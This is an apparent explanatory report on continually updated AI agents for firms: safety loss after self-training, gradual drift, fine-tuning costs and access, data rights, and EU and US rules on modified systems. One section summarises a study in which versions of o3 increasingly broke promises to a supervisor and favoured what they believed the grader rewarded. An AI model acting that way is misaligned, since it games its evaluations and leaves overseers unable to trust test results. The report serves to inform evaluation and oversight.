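Models that generate their own training tasks have a similar problem. Shao and colleagues found that all the models they tested were less safe after such training, and that the decline was gradual in the two they followed over time. Brief safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still lower than before it trained on its own tasks. Preventing the loss is therefore safer than relying on repairing it. A firm can do that by running the same refusal and privacy tests before and after every fine-tuning job, and keeping the old weights if the new ones do worse. The tests should also include harmless questions that sound dangerous, or the firm may choose a model that refuses too much.

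### Models that side with their grader

Such tests assume that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader scores highly, so a model might learn to do what its developer wants, or to work out what the grader will reward and do that. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to separate them. The team took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. One copy learned from invented documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other learned that the grader rewards honesty while the leaders want the task finished.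 Both copies were then given a task they could complete only by using a certain tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. The same trend appeared in trivial choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. As training went on, the models increasingly favored the grader over users or leaders, but their choices between users and leaders changed comparatively little, so later versions had probably not just become better at learning from documents.

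The study covers one training run and mostly short programming tasks. The versions of o3 it examined had no safety training, so it doesn't describe the o3 that customers used. But the mechanism is general, and it grew stronger when a model was trained to cheat on tests. In one open model, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 points.

A good test result may therefore be weaker evidence for a deployer than it looks. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, adding more tests of the same kind won't help much. Højmark and colleagues suggest that developers could use their measurement as an early warning during training, though nobody has yet validated it for that purpose. A bank can't run the measurement on a model it rents, but it can inspect a random sample of real conversations, as Meituan does, to check whether the agent follows the rules as reliably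 as it did in the tests.

### Slow drift

Even a careful comparison with the previous version can miss a gradual decline. Suppose 95% of the agent's replies explain fees correctly, and every monthly update lowers that rate by half a percentage point. If the bank tests each version on 500 new cases, chance alone can shift the measured difference between two versions by about 2.7 points in either direction. Each update would usually pass, and all twelve could pass in a year while the rate fell to 89%.

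The bank can address this by keeping the launch version and also comparing every new version with it. The six-point loss would then be far too large to attribute to chance. If the bank rents the model, it can do this only while the supplier still offers the old one, but it can at least keep the old test results and a dated copy of the agent's notes.

Those copies also matter for rollback, which is harder for a memory than for weights. Before anyone notices a false note, the agent may have used it to write other notes, a skill or a new instruction, and deleting the original leaves these in place. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on how to repair such derived material, or on whether the harm returns once the agent starts learning again. Restoring last month's memory would remove all the derived material, but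 also everything useful the agent had learned since. If each note records which earlier notes it came from, the bank can delete more selectively.

Limiting what the agent may edit reduces the number of things that can drift. The unchanged twins in SEABench in effect tested the strictest limit, which is no edits at all, and they failed less often but also completed less work. Among the failures that the search uncovered, changed tools caused more than changed instructions or memory, so tools are the obvious place to start adding limits. The agent should not be able to edit the tests that decide whether its changes stay. Researchers do not yet know which intermediate limits keep most of the benefit.

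None of this protects qualities that nobody measures. An agent could become slightly less willing to admit that it doesn't know something, or slightly keener to recommend the bank's own products, while every score stayed the same or rose. Nobody knows how common such drift is in real deployments. The GPT-4o episode suggests that people can sometimes notice a change before they measure it, so the bank could ask employees to compare conversations from January and June without telling them which are which. This takes time and works best for changes visible within a single conversation. A slight bias in which customers receive refunds would appear only in the totals, so the bank would have to track those to detect it.

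## What do cost, data and contracts allow a firm to do?

A firm that rents its model can usually change the agent's instructions, notes and tools as often as it likes. Training the model is much harder to justify, because the firm needs a large volume of work to spread the cost over and may never be able to tell from customer ratings whether the training helped. The developers of the leading models also let customers train very few of them.

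### What firms do in practice

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 teams that had agents in service or in trials, and on a survey of 306 people who build agents. Its main survey results come from the 86 respondents whose systems were in production or a pilot phase.

| Practice | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Uses ready-made models without changing the weights | 70% | 14 of 20 interviewed teams |
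| Uses closed models, such as Claude or GPT | 85% | 17 of 20 interviewed teams |
| Has no fixed set of test tasks with known answers | 75% | 15 of 20 interviewed teams |
| Has people check the agent's work | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| Uses a model as judge | 52% | 31 survey answers |
| Lets the agent take at most 10 steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 survey answers |

These percentages are rough, because even a random sample of 31 would have a margin of error of about 15 points, and this sample wasn't random. The researchers found respondents through Berkeley events and their own professional networks, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The data are from April to November 2025. Respondents could name several ways of checking, so the 74% doesn't mean people did all the checking at those firms. In the interviews, every team that used a model to judge work also had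 people review some of it, typically the doubtful cases and a random sample of the rest.

The teams' reasons are more informative than the percentages. Fine-tuning took a lot of effort, and teams had to repeat it whenever the base model changed. Two teams said ready-made models already did what they needed. The price of a leading model seemed negligible to teams whose agents saved time for medical staff or senior engineers.

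Six teams used models with further training, some only for certain clients. One had so much infrastructure maintenance to automate that renting a model would have cost too much, and its company already owned the processors. Speed may be another reason for further training, since three of the four teams with a firm limit on response time had changed the weights.

A smaller survey suggests that evaluation is still a weak point. *AlphaEval* (2026), which turns companies' real requirements into tests for agents, reports answers from 27 companies that make AI products. Seventeen had little confidence that model updates improved their products, and seven had no explicit criteria for judging them. At 19, developers did the testing as a side task. A firm that can't reliably evaluate updates could pay for a training loop and not know whether it worked.

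### When a training loop pays for itself

A training loop has fixed costs, such as engineers, inspections and tests, which the firm pays however many tasks the agent handles. The loop pays for itself once the savings on individual tasks cover them:

break-even volume = fixed cost of the loop / saving per task

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a loop would cost the bank £400,000 a year and that its own model would save 8p per conversation. The bank would need 5 million conversations a year to break even. At 20,000 a month, or 240,000 a year, the model would save only £19,200.

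Preventing mistakes can save a firm more than making answers cheaper. If each mistake costs £10 to put right and the loop prevents two mistakes per 100 conversations, the saving rises by 20p per conversation and the break-even volume falls to about 1.4 million conversations. That is still six times the bank's volume, but a firm whose mistakes cost hundreds of pounds each might find the loop worthwhile at a modest volume.

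Meituan's replacement of GPT-5.4 with its own model lowered the serving cost per order by 70.5%. Jiang and colleagues also report that the cost of running the model itself fell by 92.8%, and that the rest of the bill is a fixed machine cost that doesn't depend on the model. Together, the two percentages imply roughly this breakdown:

| Cost per order, with the original total set to 100 | GPT-5.4 | Meituan's model |
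|---|---|---|
| Running the model | 76 | 5.5 |
| Other machines | 24 | 24 |
| Total | 100 | 29.5 |

These costs determine the saving per task. Meituan's figure leaves out the research and extra staff, which are part of the loop's fixed cost, so nobody can calculate Meituan's break-even volume from the published numbers. The figure apparently also leaves out the outside model's inspections, which would reduce the saving per task.

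A firm considering a training loop today should compare it with the cheapest ready-made model that does the job well enough. Meituan compared its model with the expensive one it already used. If the bank could get 5p of its 8p saving per conversation by renting a smaller model, its own model would save only another 3p, and the break-even volume would rise from 5 million to 13.3 million conversations. Falling prices for rented models would raise it further.

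A firm that fine-tunes a rented model avoids the cost of running its own, but the developer may charge more to use the tuned version. According to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*, a tuned version of a Gemini 3 or later model costs 1.5 times as much to run as the base model. Tuning can make long instructions and examples unnecessary, but at that price the bank would have to cut the amount of text it pays to process by a third to spend the same as before. Tuning therefore makes more financial sense when it lets a small model replace one that costs several times as much.

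### How many ratings it takes to see a small gain

Once the bank has a new version, it has to find out whether customers prefer it. Let p be the share of customers who are satisfied and n the number of ratings for each version. The difference between the two measured shares then has a standard error, the typical size of its chance variation, of

√(2p(1 − p)/n).

For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level, d has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives 2 × 2.8² × p(1 − p)/d², or about

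n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d².

If 80% of customers are satisfied and the new version raises that by 1.7 percentage points, the gain Meituan measured for its last version, the bank would need about 8,900 ratings for each version to detect the difference. Most customers never give a rating. If customers rated 5% of the bank's 20,000 monthly conversations (another invented number), it would collect 1,000 ratings a month, or 500 for each version.

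| True gain in satisfaction | Ratings needed for each version | Time the bank would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 points | 8,900 | 18 months |
| 5 points | 1,000 | 2 months |
| 10 points | 260 | 2 weeks |

Because d is squared, halving the gain quadruples the number of ratings needed to confirm it. The bank would need a year and a half to confirm the smallest gain in the table, and its supplier might have retired the model by then. A company with a hundred times the bank's traffic could confirm the same gain in less than a week, so it could improve far faster using the same training method.

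Even Meituan was well short of this number. If about 80% of its customers were satisfied and the two models received equal numbers of ratings, the reported p-value of 0.47 implies only about 560 ratings for each. At that rate, Meituan would have needed about five months instead of ten days to reliably detect a gain of 1.7 points.

The bank could release new versions without waiting, but some of them would make the service worse. After a month, the standard error would be about 2.5 points, so a version that was 1.7 points worse would look better about a quarter of the time.

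Checking conversations is often more efficient than waiting for ratings, because the bank can use every conversation, including those nobody rated. Suppose a new version cuts the share of conversations with a mistake from 5% to 2.5%. The same formula, with p set to the average of the two rates, gives about 920 conversations for each version. At ten minutes each, an employee could check them all in about 300 hours. That is expensive, but the bank would have an answer in weeks. It could also combine several small changes into one release and test them together, though it wouldn't learn which of them had helped.

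Some work gives no quick feedback of either kind. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed has an agent that handles insurance approvals. Its mistakes become visible only later, as financial losses or delays for patients. More traffic doesn't solve this problem, because each version has to stay in service long enough for its consequences to appear.

### Which models a customer can fine-tune

In 2025, most of the interviewed teams chose not to change their models' weights. A firm starting now has less choice, because several developers have closed their fine-tuning services or never offered fine-tuning for their leading models.

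OpenAI's *Model optimization* lists the GPT-4.1 family, GPT-4o and o4-mini as models that customers can fine-tune, but none from the GPT-5 or GPT-6 generations. OpenAI closed fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026. In July it also shut out organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and the remaining customers will lose access in January.

Customers may have little time to adapt. OpenAI's general policy is to give at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but it announced the January retirement of GPT-4.1 only three months ahead. OpenAI also set a 30 November shutdown date for its service for storing and running tests, so a firm that kept its tests there had to move them.

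According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, the company's own interface for developers doesn't currently offer fine-tuning, though interested customers can ask their Anthropic contact. Amazon's Bedrock, a cloud service that rents out models from many developers, used to provide another route. In June 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed one Claude model, the old Claude 3 Haiku, and seven of Meta's Llama models. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, Claude 3 Haiku and four of the Llama models have since shut down in the region where customers could tune them. The other three became "legacy" models in September, so customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs on them. Of the models on the June list, only Amazon's own are still open to tuning.

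Google is less restrictive and lets customers tune Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which are faster and cheaper models, by imitation or by reinforcement learning. Google Cloud suggests hundreds to thousands of worked examples for imitation, but only dozens to a few hundred prompts for reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, the bank could supply requests and a program that scores each answer, and Google would train an adapter to raise the score. This method suits a small firm with a good scoring program, but the bank would have to build one, and a program that compares databases can't judge whether the agent explained a fee clearly.

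Some older models stay available longer through other suppliers. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026), Microsoft's davevoutila announced that current customers could keep training those two models on Microsoft's platform. That helps a firm with a working product, but a firm without one would be investing in a model from 2024.

Open models give a firm more control. Fireworks AI, which sells training as a service, supports the DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, Gemma, GLM and Llama families. A firm that keeps a copy of the weights decides when to retire them. Renting an open model from a cloud service gives less control. AWS, for example, plans to remove DeepSeek-R1 and several Gemma 3 models from Bedrock in March 2027, though a firm using one of them can move the same model to another supplier.

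These dates also limit how long a firm has to recover what it spends on tuning. AWS promises to keep the models covered by its policy available for at least 12 months after they launch on Bedrock, so a firm that spends £400,000 on tuning one may have a year or less to recover the money before it needs a new adapter. Existing customers may also lose access to a legacy model after 15 days without using it, so a bank that keeps last year's version for comparisons or emergencies should send it a few requests every week.

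### Who may train on the conversations

The record of a conversation contains material from several sources. In the lost wallet case, the customer wrote the request and the bank's systems supplied the card's history. The rented model wrote the reply, and an employee may have corrected it. A contract may treat each part differently.

Deployers mostly worry that the supplier will train on their data. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of the agents retrieved confidential information, and one interviewed team, whose agent reads medical records, had a contract that stopped the model's developer from training on them. Large developers' business terms have usually included such a promise by default. Free and consumer accounts often come with different terms, so an employee who pastes a customer's case into a personal account may let the developer train on data that the bank's contract protects.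 But a developer that doesn't train on the bank's conversations also can't learn the bank's card rules from them.

Restrictions on the model's output are easier to overlook. Developers' terms have commonly prohibited customers from using output to develop competing models, and a firm that wants to replace its supplier may want to do something very similar. Meituan's first model learned by imitating about 15,000 of GPT-5.4's conversations and then took over part of GPT-5.4's work. A supplier could argue that such a model competes with its own because it takes away paid work. The customer could reply that it uses the model only for its own service and doesn't sell it. Who is right depends on the wording of the contract, so a firm should settle the question in writing before it collects the data.

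Changing the training method doesn't necessarily avoid the restriction. In Meituan's later rounds, an outside model diagnosed the mistakes and wrote the repairs that guided the training, although the model being trained didn't learn from another model's text. A clause that restricts only imitation might allow this, while one that restricts any use of output in developing a model might not. Jiang and colleagues recommend safeguards such as explicit authorisation and the removal of personal details, which protect customers' privacy but don't determine what the supplier allows.

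The bank can reduce the problem by recording who wrote each part of a conversation. It could then train a replacement on its employees' replies and leave out the rented model's. Corrected drafts need more care, because an employee who changes one word keeps the rest of the model's output. Training only on employees' replies would also leave the bank with fewer examples, and employees would write fewer replies as the agent took over more of the work. A firm that expects to change suppliers should therefore start saving employees' replies early.

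### Does usage data give a lasting advantage?

The case for a lasting advantage rests on a feedback loop. A company with more customers collects more data, uses it to build a better product and so attracts more customers. OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide uses the word "flywheel" for a related cycle, in which tests lead to better prompts and training data. If each extra conversation were as useful as the last, the largest company would keep extending its lead.

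Extra conversations become less useful, though, because most repeat earlier ones. If a type of failure occurs in a fraction f of conversations, the chance that a firm has never seen it after n conversations is (1 − f)ⁿ. The table compares the bank, which has 240,000 conversations a year, with a competitor that has a hundred times as many.

| How often the failure occurs | Chance the bank hasn't met it in a year | Chance the competitor hasn't |
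|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 conversations | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Once in 100,000 | 9% | Almost 0% |
| Once in a million | 79% | Almost 0% |
| Once in 100 million | 99.8% | 79% |

Within a year, both firms have seen the common failures at least once, and the competitor is ahead only on rare ones. That lead can still be valuable if a rare failure means a large fraud or a dangerous medical answer. But a firm can also invent such cases and test its agent on them. A firm also learns from a failure only if somebody recognises it, so a small firm that inspects its conversations carefully may learn more than a large one that only stores them.

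The competitor's advantage in measurement seems harder to overcome. The competitor can test dozens of small changes in the time the bank needs to test one, and small gains add up. This favours companies like Cursor, which can quickly learn from millions of daily interactions which version users prefer.

Meituan's results provide evidence for both sides. Jiang and colleagues ran several ready-made models through the same simulated test as Meituan's own, without training them on Meituan's data. The combined score is the one from Meituan's promotion gate, and higher is better.

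| Model | Trained on Meituan's data? | Confirmed mistakes | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | No | 4.60% | 96.10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No | 4.97% | 94.37 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | No | 6.44% | 93.93 |
| Meituan's first version | Yes | 6.42% | 93.29 |
| Meituan's last version | Yes, with five further rounds | 1.97% | 96.07 |

Meituan's first version had learned from thousands of real conversations, yet a competitor could have rented a model that scored slightly higher without learning from any of them. After five more rounds, Meituan's model had a much lower rate of mistakes than any ready-made model. That is a real advantage, although the inspection procedure that counted the mistakes had also chosen the training cases. On the combined score, Meituan's model only matched the one the company already rented. Its data therefore gave it a cheaper service with fewer mistakes, but not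 a clearly better one overall.

That advantage may not last long. A new ready-made model can overtake a tuned one, and training conversations lose value when the policy they follow changes, so the tuned weights are probably the least durable part of the investment. The ready-made models in the test also worked from Meituan's written procedures. Meituan can give those procedures to any model it rents and rebuild its test cases whenever the procedures change. A competitor can rent the same model but would have to write its own procedures and tests.

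## What does the law require when a deployed system keeps changing?

The law often requires a firm or a regulator to check a product before release. That check covers one version, but a system that keeps learning changes afterwards. Repeating the check for every small change would make weekly updates impossible, but never repeating it would soon leave the first check with little value. The EU's AI Act and the US medical regulator's rules contain a similar compromise. A supplier may plan a range of changes in advance and needs a new assessment only when a change falls outside that range. Product liability, bank supervision and data protection have other rules, and several can apply to the same update.

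### When a change makes a new system

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include systems that select job applicants, grade exams or judge whether a person is creditworthy, as well as safety components in products such as medical devices. The bank's agent for lost cards is probably not high-risk, but it would be if the bank let it decide who qualifies for a loan.

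Most duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops or commissions a system and supplies or uses it under its own name. Before release, the provider must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements on data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Under *Article 43* of the Act (European Commission online edition), the provider carries out this assessment without an outside body for hiring tools and most other listed uses.

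A later change can make the assessment out of date. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies, sets out the Act's definition of a substantial modification. It is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The changed system then counts as new and needs a new assessment, even if the same firm goes on using it. Under general EU guidance on product rules, though, the provider needn't repeat tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect.

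The definition doesn't distinguish between weights and harness. CERRE's list of changes that could matter includes fine-tuning, but also new tools, revised instructions that unlock new abilities, reconfigured filters and changes to human oversight. So an agent can legally become a new system even if its weights stay fixed.

### Learning that the provider planned

Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change isn't a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that the provider must also have assessed the change at that point. CERRE concludes that the system must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, because a change beyond them could create new risks.

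A usable plan would probably specify which data the system learns from, which parts may change, which tests each version must pass and what happens when a version fails. If a plan promised only that the system would "improve with use", nobody could tell whether the plan covered a particular update.

The provider can choose how broad to make the plan. A broader plan allows more updates without a new assessment, but the provider has to assess the risks of all the changes the plan allows. Because the vendor of a hiring tool assesses its own product, an overly broad plan might get no outside review until an authority investigates.

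*Article 15* applies even to planned learning. It requires the provider of a high-risk system that keeps learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, and to take measures against any loops that remain. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a model's outputs can change the data it later receives, so that the new data no longer resemble the data it learned from.

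### How a deployer becomes a provider

A firm that only uses a high-risk system has lighter duties, such as telling people about the AI and assigning competent staff to oversee it. Under *Article 25*, it takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
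- It changes the purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The last route requires no technical change. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a legal commentary, gives the example of a firm that creates an agent to sift CVs. Even if the firm only wrote instructions for a rented model, it would have to meet the Act's documentation, risk management and conformity assessment requirements for providers.

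The original provider then stops being the provider of that system but must help the new provider. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation 2026/1744), which amended the Act in July 2026, specifies that this help includes adequate technical documentation, information about known failures and, where relevant, access for testing. It also made a breach of this duty punishable by a fine. However, the duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly stated that its system may not be turned into a high-risk one. A firm should look for such a statement before it builds a hiring agent on a rented product, because it could end up with all of a provider's duties without much of the information it needs to meet them.

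### The compute threshold for modified models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Their providers must document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy on copyright. A firm that fine-tunes such a model might become the provider of the resulting model, and the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use computing power to decide when. The firm becomes a provider if

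C_modification > ⅓ × C_original,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. If the firm can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of 10²³ operations instead, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model is in the Act's class of models with systemic risk. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

Few deployers will come near the threshold. Training takes roughly 6 operations per weight for every token. Suppose a firm fine-tunes a model with 31 billion weights on 15,000 conversations, about the size of Meituan's first training set, and assume 2,000 tokens in each. One pass then takes

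6 × (31 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10⁶) ≈ 5.6 × 10¹⁸ operations.

That is about one six-thousandth of the lower fallback threshold, 3.3 × 10²². A firm that ran this job weekly would take more than a century to reach the threshold, even if every run counted towards one total. Large-scale reinforcement learning uses far more computing, so a company like Cursor would need to calculate its use carefully.

A firm that stays below the threshold does not become the provider of the *model*, but it can still become the provider of a high-risk *system* if it uses the model to rank job applicants, even if it does almost no fine-tuning.

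### When the duties begin

The July amendment postponed the high-risk duties. For hiring and the other listed uses, the delay is 16 months.

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit decisions | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components and regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

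Other systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly after that date. Under Recital 177, a "significant change" is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. A vendor could therefore release a hiring tool in 2027, leave its design unchanged and remain exempt indefinitely.

The law is less clear if that older tool learns every week. The exception for planned learning depends on a plan in the first conformity assessment, and a tool from before the deadline may never have had that assessment. Its vendor might argue that the weekly learning was always part of the design, but an authority could reply that nobody assessed where the learning might lead. A cautious vendor would write the plan and carry out the assessment before the deadline anyway.

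### Cases that still lack an answer

Article 96 of the AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. In January 2026, Interoperable Europe's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act through clear guidance* announced various guidance on the Act for that year. The Commission's list, as reposted in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes substantial modification. Draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk came out in May, but those on substantial modification had apparently not appeared by early December.

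CERRE's June paper describes several cases the guidelines would need to settle. A series of small updates may each be harmless but still add up to a different system. CERRE suggests that the authorities could consider periodically checking the accumulated change. It also recommends that routine updates should normally need no new assessment. That recommendation would benefit companies that update often, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series. The periodic check is still a good idea, because without it a provider could change a system substantially through small updates that are never assessed together.

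A planned update to one system can also disrupt another that hasn't changed. In CERRE's example, a hospital uses one program to estimate patients' risk before surgery, and a second program uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. The vendor of the risk program recalibrates it on newer patients, as its plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. The same score now means a different level of risk, so the alarm program may miss patients who are getting worse. The combination may be more dangerous even though neither program has necessarily undergone a substantial modification.

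General-purpose agents are an even harder case because they have no first assessment to compare a change with. An employer might give all its staff an assistant for ordinary office work, and someone in personnel might start using it to compare job applicants. A more autonomous agent could start comparing applicants as part of a larger task, without anyone deciding to use it for hiring. Article 25 assumes that someone changes the system's purpose, and CERRE points out that this assumption fits badly when the purpose emerges from the agent's own behaviour.

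Live comparisons of two versions, like Cursor's test of Composer, raise a similar difficulty. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions. It allows such tests of high-risk systems under rules that include a registered plan and the informed consent of the people involved. If a vendor tests an update inside a hiring tool already in service, an authority could treat the test as research on the new version or as the release of a modified system.

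### Liability for harm after an update

The AI Act sets out what a provider must do, while product liability law determines who pays when a product injures someone. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

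Under the older rules, a manufacturer could often escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. The new directive removes this defence for defects that come from software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. When a court judges whether a product is defective, it must also consider the effect of the product's ability to learn after sale. If an app that recommends insulin doses learns from a user's habits and begins to recommend dangerous doses, the manufacturer can't avoid liability just because the app was safe when the user installed it.

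Under the directive's own rule, a firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes liable as a manufacturer. If an update or continued learning substantially modifies a product, the product counts as newly supplied at that point. This normally restarts the ten-year limit on claims and could bring an older product under the new rules.

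People can claim compensation under the directive for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work, and data used for work even if also used privately. A customer who pays a fee because the bank's agent gave the wrong advice has suffered a purely financial loss, which the directive does not cover, and would have to rely on contract or consumer law.

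### Medical devices and bank models in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, and a manufacturer ordinarily has to return for another review before it makes a significant change. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get approval for certain changes along with the device. The FDA's guidance describes three parts:

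1. A description of the planned changes, specific enough for the manufacturer to verify each one.
2. A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests, the pass marks and the way users receive the update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

In February 2020, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, which uses AI to help medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, along with a plan for later changes to the software. Congress gave these plans an explicit legal basis in 2022. Such a plan might allow the manufacturer to release a version retrained on images from a new ultrasound probe, provided that it does at least as well as the old version on a fixed set of test patients. It couldn't allow changes that turn the software into a tool for diagnosing a different organ.

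The FDA's approach closely resembles the EU's exception for planned learning, but the FDA examines the plan before anyone can rely on it. The vendor of a European hiring tool writes and assesses its own plan. The FDA's review gives users more protection, but it means a slower start and less freedom to discover useful changes that nobody anticipated.

Bank supervision depends more on the bank's own controls. US supervisors set the pattern in 2011 with model risk guidance that a bank should keep a list of its models, have people independent of the developers validate them before use, monitor the results and validate material changes. The same principles applied to bought models, even if the vendor kept the details secret, so a bank could not simply accept a vendor's word that an update was minor. Supervisors have since been revising their approach, and a bank should check whether the guidance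 now in force covers AI agents.

The 2011 guidance was written for methods that turn data into numerical estimates, such as credit scores. An agent that cancels lost cards doesn't fit that description well. A bank could still follow the guidance's approach by deciding in advance which changes to the agent's notes, tools or weights are material, and giving someone outside the project the authority to block those changes.

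### Personal data in weights and notes

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has a close British equivalent, requires a firm to collect personal data for a specified purpose and not to use it later for an incompatible one. If an employer uses the CVs that applicants send to get a job to improve its own selection process as well, the new purpose is fairly close to the original, though the employer still needs a legal basis and must inform applicants. If a vendor pools CVs from many employers to improve a product it sells, the connection is weaker. Because the vendor would be using the data for its own purposes, it would also take on the legal responsibilities of a controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data.

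People can ask a firm to delete their data, but the firm can refuse in some cases, such as when it needs the data for a legal claim. If the data are in an agent's memory, the firm can search for the person's name and delete the notes it finds, along with any later notes based on them, but a model's weights have no such entries to delete. Europe's data protection authorities said in an opinion adopted in December 2024 that whether weights still contain personal data depends on how likely it is that somebody could extract those data. A firm can't assume that training has made the data anonymous, especially since Tan and colleagues' experiments showed that adapters can memorise their training records.

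The work needed to fully remove a person's influence from a model depends on how the firm trains it. Suppose a tool updates every week from the previous week's weights, and in week 52 an applicant asks the firm to delete a record that entered training in week 10. The firm would have to go back to the weights from week 9 and repeat 43 updates. If the firm instead builds each version from the same base model and a store of recent cases, it can delete the record from the store, and the next weekly version will be free of it. The second design uses more computing each week but makes deletion routine.

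The opinion of December 2024 accepts that authorities may order a firm to erase a whole model it trained unlawfully, not just a single record. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission similarly required the photo-app company Everalbum in 2021 to delete the face-recognition models it had developed with users' pictures.

### A hiring tool that updates every week

Suppose a vendor sells a retailer a tool that ranks job applicants. Recruiters choose whom to interview from the top of the list, and every weekend the vendor retrains the tool on their choices. The tool is high-risk because it helps select applicants. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't change this classification. The vendor is the provider, and the retailer is the deployer.

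The weekly learning creates exactly the kind of loop that Article 15 covers. Recruiters can't choose applicants they never see, so a small bias in the ranking reduces the number of good examples from the disadvantaged group, and the next version learns from what remains. Let r be the share of applicants from group B that the tool shortlists, divided by the share from an equally qualified group A. At launch r = 1. If each update multiplies it by 0.98, then after t weeks

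r = 0.98ᵗ.

After a year r is 0.35, so the tool shortlists about one applicant from group B for every three from group A, though no single update lowered r by more than 2%. Every update passes if the vendor's plan compares each version only with the previous one and allows a drop of up to 5%, but the sixth fails if the plan requires r to stay above 0.9 on a fixed set of test applications. The plan should therefore set its limits relative to the version the vendor assessed. The vendor could also weaken the loop by showing recruiters some randomly chosen applicants without their rank.

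To measure r for ethnic groups, for example, the vendor may need sensitive data about applicants. The July amendment allows the vendor to use such data in exceptional cases, if it can't detect the bias with synthetic or anonymous data. The vendor must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias.

The weekly update isn't the only way the tool can change. The last three rows of the table use variants from CERRE's paper.

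| Change | Likely result under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Weekly retraining stays within limits that the vendor planned and assessed | No new assessment |
| Weekly retraining takes the tool outside those limits | Probably a substantial modification, so the vendor needs a new assessment |
| The retailer alters the scoring through the vendor's own settings | Unclear, and it depends on whether the vendor's assessment covered those settings |
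| The vendor replaces the language model inside the tool | Unclear, and it depends on whether the plan covered such a replacement |
| The retailer adds video analysis and uses the tool for staff promotions | Likely a substantial modification, which makes the retailer the provider |

The retailer can avoid most surprises by getting the vendor's list of permitted changes and settings before signing, along with a promise to report any update outside the list. It can't rely on the Act for such reports. CERRE found that the Act doesn't directly require a firm that modifies a system to notify the original provider, and largely lacks a procedure for the provider to tell that firm about changes.

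A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination probably can't get compensation under the Product Liability Directive, because it doesn't cover the loss of a job opportunity. But discrimination law already applies, regardless of when the tool was released. The dispute would concern the version that ranked the applicant, which may have been in use for only seven days. The vendor therefore needs to keep every weekly version, or the means to rebuild it, and the retailer needs a record of which version produced each shortlist.

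## What would faster self-improvement at AI developers mean for their customers?

Most firms will never run a self-improving system themselves. The effects of self-improvement will reach them through their suppliers, as cheaper models, more frequent new versions and changing rules about who may use them. Current prices, retirement dates and access rules are documented. It is an inference that these will change faster because AI speeds up developers' research, and that inference is stronger for some effects than for others.

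### Falling prices

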